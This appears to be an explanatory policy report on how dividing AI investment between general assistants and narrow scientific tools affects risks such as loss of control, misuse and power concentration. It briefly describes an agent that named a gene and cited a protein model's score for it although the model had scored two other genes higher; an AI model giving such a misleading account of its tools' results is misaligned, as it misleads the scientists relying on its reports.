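# General-Purpose Assistants or Narrow Scientific Tools: How the Division of AI Investment Affects Risk

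## What is being compared

Some artificial intelligence (AI) products, such as ChatGPT, answer questions, write software and draft letters for anyone who asks. Other models help scientists with one kind of problem, such as predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Most private money for AI goes to a few companies that build the general products, and much less goes to the scientific models. The physicist Aguirre (2025) argued in *Keep the Future Human* that society should not build AI that is at once autonomous, general and smarter than people, and should build powerful tools instead. If he is right, the present division of money may add to the danger from AI, and shifting money towards scientific tools might reduce it. Testing that idea requires care in defining the two categories, since several of the best-known systems are hard to classify, and in specifying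 the alternative division of money.

### Assistants, agents and scientific tools

A general-purpose assistant is an AI system that handles a wide range of tasks for many kinds of user. It is usually built around a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from huge quantities of text and uses them to produce new text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make these systems. They first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. They then "pre-train" the model by running an algorithm on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. In post-training, people or automatic checks reward good answers and penalise bad ones. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of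 dollars.

Customers use a larger system built around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, filters and web access. Developers offer such systems through apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other firms' software use the model. A shop's customer-service chatbot may therefore run on a model that the shop had no part in making. Some developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download.

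An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, taking actions with little human direction at each step. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists creating files, acting on the web and delegating work to other agents as examples of such actions. Most current agents are general models inside extra software, called scaffolding, that supplies a memory, a browser or control of a computer. Assistants and agents often share a model, so an investor who pays for a better assistant has usually paid for much of a better agent as well.

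A narrow scientific tool is a model trained for one scientific domain that returns predictions or designs and takes no actions. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) explains how developers build such models in biology. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from protein structures measured in laboratories. It takes a protein's amino acid sequence and returns coordinates for its atoms. The developers of ESM2, another protein model, trained it without measured structures by hiding some of the amino acids in millions of sequences, having the model predict them from the rest, and correcting it. ESM2 can estimate whether a mutation is likely to damage a protein, but it cannot assess a change in DNA, because its vocabulary consists of amino acids. Protein models also learn from less data than large language models do. ESM3, among the largest protein models, learned from about 771 billion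 units of data, roughly a twentieth of the 15 trillion used to train the language model Llama 3, although the two kinds of unit do not carry equal information.

Scientific tools reach their users in several ways. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) reports that AlphaFold's database contains more than 200 million predicted structures. A biologist can look one up without running the model. A company may instead charge for use of its model, or keep the model private and sell its outputs, such as drug candidates.

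An AI scientist is an agent that plans and runs research, often by operating narrow scientific tools or laboratory equipment. An early example was Adam, a robot that King's group built to study yeast genes. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments, and revised the probability of each hypothesis based on the results. In newer systems, a language model does much of the planning. Coscientist, for example, connected language models to internet search, code execution and automated equipment to design and perform chemistry tasks. King reserves "AI Scientist" for systems that take a hypothesis through experiment to revision. He has separate names for software that does multi-step research on a computer and for "self-driving laboratories", which select and run experiments within a set domain. The broader definition is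 more useful for questions of risk because all of these systems choose their own next step.

### Generality, autonomy and the hazard of the domain

Generality, autonomy and the hazard of the domain are separate properties, so a narrow system can be autonomous, and a passive one can still be harmful. Generality is the number of domains in which a system works. Autonomy is how much the system does without a person. The hazard of the domain is how much damage competent work in that field could do. Designing viruses is more hazardous than forecasting rain, no matter who or what does it.

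*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes graded scales for autonomy and generality. Autonomy runs from A.0, where the system can act only as its operator dictates, to A.5, where it performs every task without oversight. For generality, G.1 is a single speciality such as one game, G.2 is a set of closely related tasks, G.3 spans several domains that require different abilities, and G.5 is the whole range of human cognitive work. The paper also grades the complexity of a system's goals and its "efficacy", which combines how much the system can change its surroundings with whether those surroundings are simulated, physical, or accessible to it only through people.

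Efficacy is close to hazard but does not fully capture it. A model that proposes a toxin and a model that proposes an enzyme for washing powder could score similarly on efficacy, because both affect the world through people who act on the output. Aguirre's scheme has a similar gap. It uses three properties, autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), and places the greatest danger where all three are high, regardless of subject matter. Aguirre does acknowledge in *Engineering the future*, the chapter on tools in *Keep the Future Human*, that a tool is not necessarily safe, and he compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. Hazard therefore needs its own column, even if the entries can only be rough.

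| System | Generality | Autonomy | Hazard of the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold (protein structures) | Low, about G.2 | Very low, A.1 at most | Moderate: proteins include toxins as well as medicines |
| Evo 2 (genomes) | Low, about G.2 | Very low, A.1 at most | Higher: it can write new genetic sequences |
| Chat assistant without tools (ChatGPT-3.5) | Fairly high, G.3 | Partial, A.2 | Varies with the question |
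| Self-driving car (Waymo) | Low, G.2 | High, A.4 | Serious but local: deaths on the road |
| AI scientist that runs a laboratory | G.2 to G.3 | A.3 to A.4 | Depends on what the laboratory handles |

The generality and autonomy scores for the chat assistant and the car come from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. The scores in the other rows are based on their definitions, and a reasonable person could set several of them one level higher or lower.

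AlphaFold and Evo 2 differ only in the last column, so knowing that a system is narrow does not establish that it is safe. The car is as narrow as either of them and far more autonomous than the chat assistant. An autonomous system can also be nearly harmless. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, scores A.3 but can affect only a game.

What counts as a chat assistant keeps changing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model with access to tools, as equal to ChatGPT-3.5 in generality but higher in autonomy (A.3) and efficacy. The underlying models also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools. Still, it is fairly clear that a developer can make an assistant more like an agent without making it broader. ChatGPT itself now has web access, so an assistant with no tools is an extreme case.

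The risk from an AI scientist depends almost entirely on the laboratory it works in. Adam worked on yeast, and the same design would be riskier in a laboratory that handled dangerous pathogens. Such systems also mix general and narrow AI, because a general model can call a narrow one. Cai and colleagues cite BioReason, in which a language model had to judge from a DNA sequence whether a variant causes disease. It was right 49% of the time alone and 80% with Evo 2 attached. But an agent is not necessarily as predictable as the tool it uses. Cai and colleagues also describe an agent with access to AlphaGenome, a model that predicts what stretches of DNA do. When asked which gene explained a variant's link to cholesterol, the agent named the correct gene and cited AlphaGenome's score for it, although AlphaGenome had scored two other genes higher.

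### Scientific AI and narrow AI

Specialists disagree about whether AlphaFold is narrow. Aguirre lists it as narrow, but Bengio and colleagues list AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2 as general-purpose because scientists can adapt such models to many tasks. For example, a model that predicts protein structure can also help predict which proteins interact and where small molecules bind.

European Union regulators draw the line differently. Under the indicative test in the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act, the Union's main AI law, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, images or video. AlphaFold would not ordinarily meet this test because it produces molecular structures, nor would Evo 2, which produces DNA. The Commission allows exceptions, so a model below the compute threshold can still count if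 its abilities are broad, and one above it can be excluded if they are narrow. For example, models for weather forecasting or transcription fall outside the definition even above the threshold if they lack wider abilities, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

The comparison is difficult partly because scientific models vary in breadth. In *Defining Foundation Models for Computational Science*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) complained that researchers call their models "foundation models", a term for broad and reusable models, without showing that they are broad. Their definition requires a model to work across different scientific problems, tasks and physical conditions without retraining from scratch, and they find that several models with the label don't meet it. Cai and colleagues take a similar view of biology models, which they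 consider foundational mainly within the range of each model's own data and task. On that view, AlphaFold and Evo 2 are versatile within biology but of little use outside it, so they count as narrow for a comparison with ChatGPT.

The label "AI for science" covers more than narrow scientific models. Co-Scientist, a system in which several agents generate, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, is AI for science but not a narrow tool. Some narrow tools, such as transcription software, have no special connection with science. A fund for AI in science may pay for new protein models, or for general agents that read papers and run laboratories. Counting the whole fund as money for narrow tools would therefore overstate how much goes to systems that do not act on their own.

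### Four risks

Loss of control here means harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and that they cannot easily stop. Bengio and colleagues use the term more strictly, for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Autonomy affects this risk most directly, because a model that returns a set of coordinates and then stops has little opportunity to resist control.

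Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with the help of an AI system, through fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. Passive tools can be misused too. Keep the Future Human describes a malicious person who wants a chemical weapon. With enough money he could hire a team of chemists, but he would have trouble finding them and persuading them to help. A capable and obedient AI system would remove both difficulties. The risk of misuse therefore depends more on how dangerous the domain is and how easily people can access the system than on how autonomous the system is.

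AI that works exactly as its owners intend can still put too much power in a few hands. Aguirre worries about governments and a handful of giant companies, and King warns that AI scientists could concentrate scientific power. For this risk, the developer's size and ownership matter at least as much as the system's design.

Competitive haste occurs when developers neglect safety because they fear a rival will get ahead. Bengio and colleagues note that the pace of development can pressure developers to put speed before risk management. Generality probably makes this worse because there is more to win. Aguirre points out that a company with a general system can try to sell it in every sector at once instead of choosing one. Developers of scientific tools may also race each other for a patent or a drug, but each of those races is for a smaller market.

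### Three comparisons

A different division of money can mean any of three changes, and whether it would be safer is a separate question for each. A shift keeps the total the same but moves some of it from general AI to scientific tools. An addition gives scientific tools extra money and leaves spending on general AI unchanged. A cut reduces spending on general AI without putting the difference into tools.

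Advocates of tools do not always say whether they want to shift investment from general systems to tools, add new investment in tools, or cut work on general systems. The chapter on tools in Aguirre's Keep the Future Human contains a version of each. Aguirre expects that limits on model size would lead companies to shift resources toward smaller, more specialised systems. He also proposes adding a national investment project in science with AI, run by American research agencies. His central demand, that governments prevent the most powerful general systems altogether, would cut one line of work.

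Adding money for scientific tools, cutting money for general AI, and shifting money from general AI to tools can affect risk differently. Let *g* be the change in total risk from one more dollar for general AI, and *s* the change from one more dollar for scientific tools. For small sums, an addition changes risk by *s* per dollar, a cut by −*g*, and a shift by *s* − *g*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *g* is 3 and *s* is 1, because tools bring some dangers of their own. A shift then lowers risk by 2 and a cut lowers it by 3, but an addition raises it by 1. If a government saw that a shift would lower risk, but only spent more on tools and didn't cut general AI, it would increase risk. If tools instead mostly protect people, so that *s* is −1 while *g* is still 3, all three policies lower risk, and the shift lowers it most, by 4.

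In practice, new spending on one kind of AI may reduce spending on another, an effect called displacement, for instance because both compete for the same engineers and chips. If each new dollar for tools takes *d* dollars away from general AI, the addition changes risk by *s* − *dg*. If *g* is 3 and *s* is 1, the addition reduces risk only when *d* is greater than one third. Spending on one kind of AI can also lead to progress in another, which is called spillover. For example, a better genome model may make an AI scientist more capable, and *s* should then include some of the danger from agents.

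Each of the four risks has its own *g* and *s*, so the same shift in spending could lower one risk and raise another. For example, moving a dollar from agents to genome models could make loss of control less likely and misuse more likely.

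## How venture money and computing power are divided

OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, raised $217 billion from investors in the first half of 2026. That was 43% of the $510 billion in venture capital that startups raised worldwide in those six months. Venture capital, the money investors give young private companies in return for shares, is the easiest part of AI spending to count. But the firms that count it have no category for narrow scientific tools, and their totals leave out several large sources of money. The computing power that developers use to train their models is a second measure of the division, and it also helps show how much more money scientific tools could use.

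### Crunchbase's figures

The $510 billion and $217 billion figures come from Crunchbase, a startup funding database, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026). Three deals account for almost all of OpenAI and Anthropic's share. OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic $30.6 billion in the first quarter, according to the accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2026), and Anthropic raised another $65 billion in the second.

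Capital concentration, the share of a field's investment that goes to its few largest recipients, was much lower a year earlier. Venture Capital Journal's *Funding for AI dominated in VC in 2025* reports that Crunchbase counted $203 billion of funding for AI startups in 2025, 75% more than in 2024, and that about 40% of it went to companies that build foundation models. A later count by Crunchbase and HumanX, a conference company, came to $211 billion, according to The AI Economy's *Half of All VC Dollars Went to AI in 2025*. Dataconomy breaks that total into $87 billion for foundation model companies, including $58.5 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, and about $124 billion for everything else, such as robotics, health care, security, chips and cloud computing. Startups of all kinds raised $440 billion that year, so OpenAI and Anthropic took about 13% of the total, a share that roughly tripled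 in the next six months.

| Period | All venture funding | AI's part | Largest recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $440 billion | $203–211 billion, a little under half | OpenAI and Anthropic: $58.5 billion (13%) |
| First half of 2026 | $510 billion | More than 70% in the second quarter | OpenAI and Anthropic: $217 billion (43%) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $159 billion | $102 billion (64%) | 27 companies with $1 billion or more each: about a third |

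Venture funding became less concentrated in the third quarter of 2026. A record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more each, up from 16 in the second quarter, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). Those 27 took about a third of all funding, whereas the 16 had taken 53%. The largest recipients were Databricks, which sells data software, and Safe Superintelligence, a lab that wants to build AI more capable than people. Each raised $5 billion, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can have raised more than that in the quarter. Because these two companies raise money in a few very large rounds, funding will look less concentrated in a quarter without one, even if investors have not changed their minds about where AI is going.

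Much of the remaining money went into equipment. Data centre, semiconductor, energy, robotics and aerospace companies each raised $10 billion or more in the third quarter. General-purpose models use a great deal of the chips and electricity that such companies supply, but scientific models use some too, so this money can't be counted wholly towards either.

### Why the trackers disagree

KPMG, which gets its data from PitchBook, another company that tracks private investment, reports higher totals than Crunchbase. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) counts $332.9 billion in the first quarter and $227.4 billion in the second, a total of $560.3 billion, about 10% above Crunchbase. For the third quarter, KPMG has $170.9 billion against Crunchbase's $159 billion, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant's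 *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) gives $698.3 billion for the first three quarters, between the sums of Crunchbase's figures ($669 billion) and KPMG's ($731 billion).

Some of these gaps arise because trackers have different rules about what counts as a venture deal. PitchBook counts shares that outside investors buy in startups, whether the buyer is a venture fund, a wealthy individual or a large corporation, and it includes deals that are partly debt. It leaves out money from accelerators, which are short training programmes for new companies, and usually leaves out rounds in which a private equity firm is the only investor.

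Quarterly totals also depend on when trackers count each round. In a July press release, KPMG (2026) listed $1.3 billion for Wayve, a British self-driving car company, among the second quarter's largest rounds. According to KPMG's full report, Wayve had announced the round in the first quarter and added to it in the second, so two careful trackers could put most of that money in different quarters.

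Trackers also revise their totals as they learn of more deals. Crunchbase first put venture funding for 2025 at $425 billion, the figure TechRound reported, and later raised it to $440 billion. It has probably revised its figure for the second quarter of 2026 too. The original was $205 billion, but International Business Times reports that third-quarter funding was 25% lower than in the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $212 billion.

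Using KPMG's total of $560.3 billion lowers OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of all venture money in the first half of 2026 only from 43% to 39%. The definition of an "AI company" makes a far bigger difference. Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) put AI at just over a quarter of global venture funding in 2025, while Crunchbase put it at about half.

S&P Global (2026) reports that generative AI application firms raised $217.7 billion in the first half of 2026, almost exactly what Crunchbase recorded for OpenAI and Anthropic alone. S&P Global puts OpenAI's round at $120 billion and Anthropic's second-quarter round at $65 billion. If it also counted Anthropic's $30.6 billion from the first quarter, only about $2 billion would be left for every other company in the category, but DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of language models, raised $7.4 billion by itself. S&P Global must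 be using narrower boundaries or different dates, so dividing its total by Crunchbase's would not give a meaningful share.

Large rounds account for a higher share of venture money in the United States. PitchBook found that rounds of $100 million or more took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half of 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*. The newsletter writer Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, puts AI's share at 82.7% of the $515.8 billion that US startups raised in the first nine months of the year. The first figure measures deal size and the second measures funding for companies labeled as AI, so a $2 billion round would raise both whether it went to a drug-design company or a chatbot company.

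### Which science companies build narrow tools

The trackers' categories don't separate scientific tools from general AI. Crunchbase counted Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company in London, as a "frontier lab" alongside DeepSeek, while KPMG called it "AI-driven healthtech". Finding out how much money goes to narrow tools therefore requires classifying companies one at a time, and four that raised money in 2026 show how difficult that can be.

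Isomorphic is the largest of the four with a reasonable claim to be building narrow tools. It grew out of the work on AlphaFold, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, is one of its main investors. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a $2.1 billion round on 12 May 2026. *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the company raised another $5 billion six months later. Its main product is a set of models that predict how molecules behave, so that chemists can design and refine possible medicines. But in its November announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) also described "proprietary agents" that reason about biological systems and work with these models. The company will spend part of the new money on preparing drugs for clinical trials. It did not say how it would divide the $5 billion between models, agents and drug development, so the full amount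 is an upper limit on what the round provides for narrow tools.

Boltz is much smaller and closer to the definition. It develops open-source models that predict how proteins and small molecules interact and how strongly they bind. TechRepublic's *Boltz Bags $28M Funding and Pfizer Partnership for Biomolecular AI Boost* (2026) reports that by January 2026 it had raised $28 million and signed an agreement with Pfizer. In a16z's *Building AI Foundation Models for Molecular Design* (2026), one of its investors says that Boltz sells modelling infrastructure to other companies and does not develop medicines itself. Even so, its platform includes agents that design molecules. The company also expects agents to use its models, as the title of Buntz's *Boltz built its drug-discovery API 'for agents as much as for people'* (2026) indicates. Investment in Boltz's narrow tools therefore also makes agents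 more useful.

Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos leads with the former Google executive Vik Bajaj, raised $12 billion in June 2026 at a valuation of $41 billion. According to Semafor's *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things*, the company wants to do for engineering and manufacturing what large language models have done for text. Bezos calls the goal an "artificial general engineer". Prometheus has a more specialised market than OpenAI, but it isn't building a narrow scientific tool. A system that could help design an engine, a medical device and a factory would cover several domains that require different skills, which puts it at about G.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality scale, level with a chat assistant. Its autonomy is harder to place, because Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026) describes the product as apparently both a replacement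 for human engineers and a copilot for them.

Discovery Loop also describes its work as AI for science and engineering. Jeff Dean and three colleagues founded it in August 2026, and on 2 December he announced a first funding round of $1.2 billion. Dean (2026) writes in *Our Seed Round* that the company has run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which agents try to improve its models and software. This makes it something like an AI scientist that studies AI. Of the four companies, it is the furthest from a narrow tool, and an investor worried about loss of control would have little reason to prefer it to a general-purpose lab.

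Money is also concentrated among the science companies. Isomorphic's May round was 75 times as large as the $28 million that Boltz raised. Healthcare and biotech startups together raised $15.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (Chauhan, 2025), and Isomorphic's November round equalled nearly a third of that. Shifting capital towards tools could therefore enrich a few large toolmakers and do little to reduce the concentration of power.

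#### A worked example

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion. Isomorphic's first round, on 12 May, was $2.1 billion, so the ratio is about 103 to 1 if Isomorphic is the only company counted on the scientific side. Including Prometheus's round of 11 June raises the scientific total to $14.1 billion and lowers the ratio to about 15 to 1. These figures exclude Isomorphic's $5 billion and Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion, which came later.

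| Classification | General side | Scientific side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic is scientific; Prometheus is left out | $217 billion | $2.1 billion | 103 to 1 |
| Isomorphic and Prometheus are both scientific | $217 billion | $14.1 billion | 15 to 1 |
| Isomorphic is scientific; Prometheus is general | $229 billion | $2.1 billion | 109 to 1 |
| As in the first row, but only half of Isomorphic's money pays for narrow models | $217 billion | $1.05 billion | 207 to 1 |

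The one-half in the last row is invented. The example shows how sensitive the ratio is to classification and is not a full count of either side. It omits many small companies that make scientific models. It also omits xAI, DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot AI, which develop general models and together raised about $32 billion in the same six months. Still, the general side is at least fifteen times larger in every row, including the row where Prometheus is treated generously. It is therefore safe to say that investors favour general AI, but whether they favour it by a hundred to one depends mostly on how one classifies Prometheus.

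The later rounds narrow the gap somewhat. Isomorphic raised $7.1 billion in all of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised about 31 times that amount in the first half of the year alone, and anything they raised after June would widen the gap again.

### What venture totals leave out

Venture totals include some corporate money. In the second quarter of 2026, KPMG counted $149.1 billion in rounds with at least one corporate investor, about two thirds of all venture funding. That figure includes money from the other investors in those rounds, so the corporations themselves put in less.

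The venture totals exclude what companies spend on their own research and data centres. Alphabet's Google DeepMind built both AlphaFold and the Gemini models, which compete with ChatGPT, without needing a venture round. A complete account would add internal spending by Alphabet, other technology companies, and drug companies that build their own models to the general and scientific totals. The general total would very likely grow more, because training and running general models takes far more computing. How much more is uncertain, since companies seldom publish separate budgets for their scientific models.

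A ratio based on venture capital alone also leaves out public and charitable money, which probably matters more for scientific tools than for general-purpose assistants. Evo 2 came mainly from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, in collaboration with Nvidia and several universities. AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures that scientists have been adding to since 1971, largely with government funding.

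Another problem is that companies leave the venture data when they list their shares. PitchBook excludes late-stage growth rounds by companies that have already completed a listing, a merger or a buyout. xAI raised $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX then bought xAI for $250 billion and in June sold $75 billion of its own shares to the public, or $85.7 billion including the extra shares taken up by the banks handling the sale. Any money SpaceX now spends on xAI's models comes from the accounts of a listed company. In the second quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially for listings. Once a company of that size is public, venture capital will look less concentrated and more favourable to scientific tools, even if the company is spending more than before.

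These figures also leave out borrowing. Data centre companies finance much of their construction with debt, and by October 2026 some were having trouble. Dominguez reports that the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, were yielding 15%, when the business needed rates closer to 6%. Firmus, another builder, withdrew a listing that it had hoped would value it at $30 billion.

Shares in chip companies fell as well. In mid-October Financial News reported that SOXX, a fund that holds such shares, had fallen 11.6%. A fall in share prices makes it more expensive for listed companies to raise money and can make private investors cautious. But Isomorphic announced its $5 billion round on 17 November, and Discovery Loop announced its $1.2 billion round in December. Investors may have agreed the terms earlier, so the two rounds are weak evidence that science companies can escape a downturn,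 but they suggest that science companies could still raise private money after chip shares fell.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. For most large models, multiplying the number of parameters, or weights, by the number of units of training data and then by six gives a good approximation. Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each unit of data and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights.

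Evo 2, the genome model, has about 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The rule gives 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion units of text, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 17 times as much. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, lists similar figures for both in its database, along with estimates for models whose developers publish less.

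| Model | What it models | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structures | 2021 | 3 × 10²¹ | about 170,000 times as much |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | about 470 times as much |
| Evo 2 | Genomes | 2025 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | about 220 times as much |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Language | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | about 13 times as much |
| Grok 4 | Language | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | – |

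Among models released by the middle of 2025, the largest language model used a little over two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more training compute than the largest biological models. The gap between Grok 4 and AlphaFold 2 is more than five orders of magnitude. AlphaFold 2 solved a problem that had occupied biologists for half a century, so training compute is a poor guide to a scientific model's value and better reflects what the developer had to spend.

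The gap in compute was probably widening. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used for leading general models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Its *Biology AI Models Are Scaling Rapidly* (2025) put growth for leading biological models at two- to fourfold a year since 2021, after faster growth in the preceding years. At the midpoints of those ranges, 4.5-fold for general models and threefold for biological ones, the gap would grow by half each year. At the extremes, it could hold steady or more than double. If compute for leading general models kept growing four- to fivefold a year after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, a leading model at the end of 2026 would have used roughly eight to eleven times as much as Grok 4.

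These figures cover single training runs. They leave out failed experiments and the computing a model uses after release, which can be large for an assistant with hundreds of millions of users. A protein database that biologists consult online needs very little. Total AI computing is therefore likely to be divided more unevenly than training compute.

### Data and the room for more money

A developer of scientific models who suddenly had a hundred times more computing power would often struggle to use it well, because there may not be enough suitable data to learn from. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave a formula that makes the reason clear. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and found that a model's error, *L*, roughly follows

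*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of data, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their experiments. *E* is the error that no model could remove. A bigger model makes the second term smaller, and more data makes the third smaller. If *D* is fixed, a developer can spend any amount on a bigger model and the error will never fall below *E* + *B*/*D*ᵝ. The constants for proteins or weather will differ from those for language, and the formula may fit them less well. But the same logic applies wherever a model has to learn from a limited stock of examples.

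ESM3 was already reusing its 771 billion units of data. The model has 98 billion parameters and was trained with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the rule of six implies that it processed about 1.8 trillion units, or more than two passes through the data on average. Repeating data helps at first, but the gains then shrink.

Larger models have also failed to do better on some biological tasks. ProteinGym tests models by comparing their predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. The 650-million-parameter version of ESM2 scores slightly higher on it than the 15-billion-parameter version, although the larger one is better at filling in hidden amino acids. A model can become very good at predicting which sequences evolution has produced without learning much more about what a particular mutation does. Laboratory measurements of mutations' effects would help models learn this, but they are scarce.

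What it would take to get more data varies from field to field:

- **Protein structures.** AlphaFold 2 learned from roughly 170,000 measured structures. The Protein Data Bank's managers have used a figure of about $100,000 for the average cost of determining one. At that price, $1 billion would buy 10,000 new structures, an increase of about 6%. DeepMind also trained the model on some 350,000 of its own confident predictions, a cheaper source, but one that can repeat the model's mistakes.
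- **Weather.** GraphCast, a forecasting model from Google DeepMind, learned from 39 years of reconstructed global weather. Better instruments will improve future records, but no one can buy another century of detailed observations from the past.
- **Chemistry.** Here computers can produce much of the data by simulating molecules from the laws of physics. Meta and its partners used about six billion processor hours to make Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million such calculations. At two cents an hour, which is only a rough price, that would cost $120 million.
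- **Genomes.** Raw sequences are plentiful, as Evo 2's 9.3 trillion letters show. Experiments that reveal what a stretch of DNA does in a living cell are much slower and harder to automate.

Training would take up only a small share of a large investment, by a rough estimate. If an advanced AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour to rent, training Evo 2 once would take about 1.5 million chip-hours and cost around $4 million. Isomorphic's $2.1 billion would pay for more than 500 such runs. A real project would need many trial runs and a well-paid staff, so its total bill would be several times higher, but computing would still be a modest part of a multibillion-dollar budget.

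The companies' plans fit this arithmetic. Isomorphic is putting money into drug candidates and clinical development as well as models. Bezos told CNBC that Prometheus needs so much capital because computing and building specialised training data are expensive, GeekWire reports. If investors moved $100 billion from general models to scientific tools, developers could not sensibly spend most of it on training bigger versions of today's models. They would have to build laboratories, run simulations, make measurements and test drugs, and much of that work takes years. Scientific tools could probably absorb several billion more dollars fairly quickly, especially in chemistry, but hundreds of billions would be hard to use without a long expansion of experimental science.

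This also affects how far money for tools would displace spending on general AI. Laboratory equipment and clinical trials do not use the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic want. Competition for skilled machine-learning researchers is more plausible, since Isomorphic and the general labs hire from the same pool. A policy that added money for scientific data would therefore leave most spending on general models in place, and *d* in the formula for an addition, *s* − *dg*, would be close to zero. Whether the addition made AI safer would then depend almost entirely on *s*, the effect of the tools.

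## Differential technological development

Extra money for scientific tools makes the world safer only if the tools protect people more than they endanger them. The best-known argument that they will draws on differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. The philosophers and technologists who developed this idea were thinking about engineered diseases and self-copying machines as much as AI. Applying it to AI investment requires several more steps of argument, some much easier to defend than others.

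### From Bostrom to Buterin

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), a survey of ways humanity might destroy itself or permanently ruin its prospects. He doubted that governments could stop everyone from developing a technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal if the banned technology is a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild. Governments do have some power over how fast technologies arrive, however, and so perhaps over their order. In biotechnology, Bostrom wanted faster work on vaccines, drugs, sensors and diagnostics, and slower work on biological weapons.

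He also listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies to speed up. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that having it early would help with other threats. For example, it could shorten the time between the first destructive nanomachines and a working defence against them. The paper that introduced differential development therefore recommended accelerating a technology that many of the idea's present supporters want to slow. The scientist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), replies that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

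Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) clarified the question of timing by distinguishing state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as the world remains vulnerable to it. A step risk comes with a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Delaying the transition gives researchers longer to prepare for it, but state risks accumulate in the meantime.

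McAleese (2022) put rough numbers on this trade-off in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessing that each year of delay would lower the chance of catastrophe from superintelligence by about one percentage point. All natural risks together add only about 0.0001 percentage points a year, based on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. Even if McAleese's guess were a thousand times too high, asteroids and volcanoes would be no reason to hurry. Human-made dangers such as engineered pandemics are much larger and might justify hurrying. But if vaccines and detectors could handle those dangers, Bostrom's case for an early superintelligence would be weaker.

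*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea for research funders and regulators. It recommends advancing safety, defensive and substitute technologies ahead of the risks they address. A later book chapter by Sandberg, one of the co-authors, has the same title and gives examples. Carbon capture is a safety technology because it modifies the power station that causes the harm. Seat belts are defensive because they protect people without changing how the car works. Solar power is a substitute for fossil fuel because it supplies the same energy with less risk.

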